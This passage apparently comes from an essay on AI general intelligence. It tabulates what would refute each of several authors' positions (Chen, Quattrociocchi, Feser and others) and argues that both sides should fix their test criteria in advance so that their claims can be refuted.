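| Chen and colleagues: current models are generally intelligent | Ordinary people readily learn many kinds of computer task that the models fail, even with good memory tools and the same instruction |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues: models lack flexibility under novelty | Models handle many new kinds of task as reliably as people, without training aimed at those tasks |
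| Subasioglu and Subasioglu: the cascade doesn't measure one property | Results in the tiers accurately predict how models do on quite different, unfamiliar work |
| Vannacci: the known mechanism explains the behaviour | No output of a computer could count, because its program always explains it |
| Feser: computers only simulate intelligence | Nothing that a computer does, on his account |

Chen and colleagues also risk making their view impossible to refute. ZDNet Korea reports their complaint that sceptics respond to every success by predicting failure at the next stage. But a defender of the essay can likewise respond to each new failure by pointing to a person with the same weakness. Both sides could avoid this by choosing the tasks, the human comparison group and the number of allowed failures before anyone runs the test.
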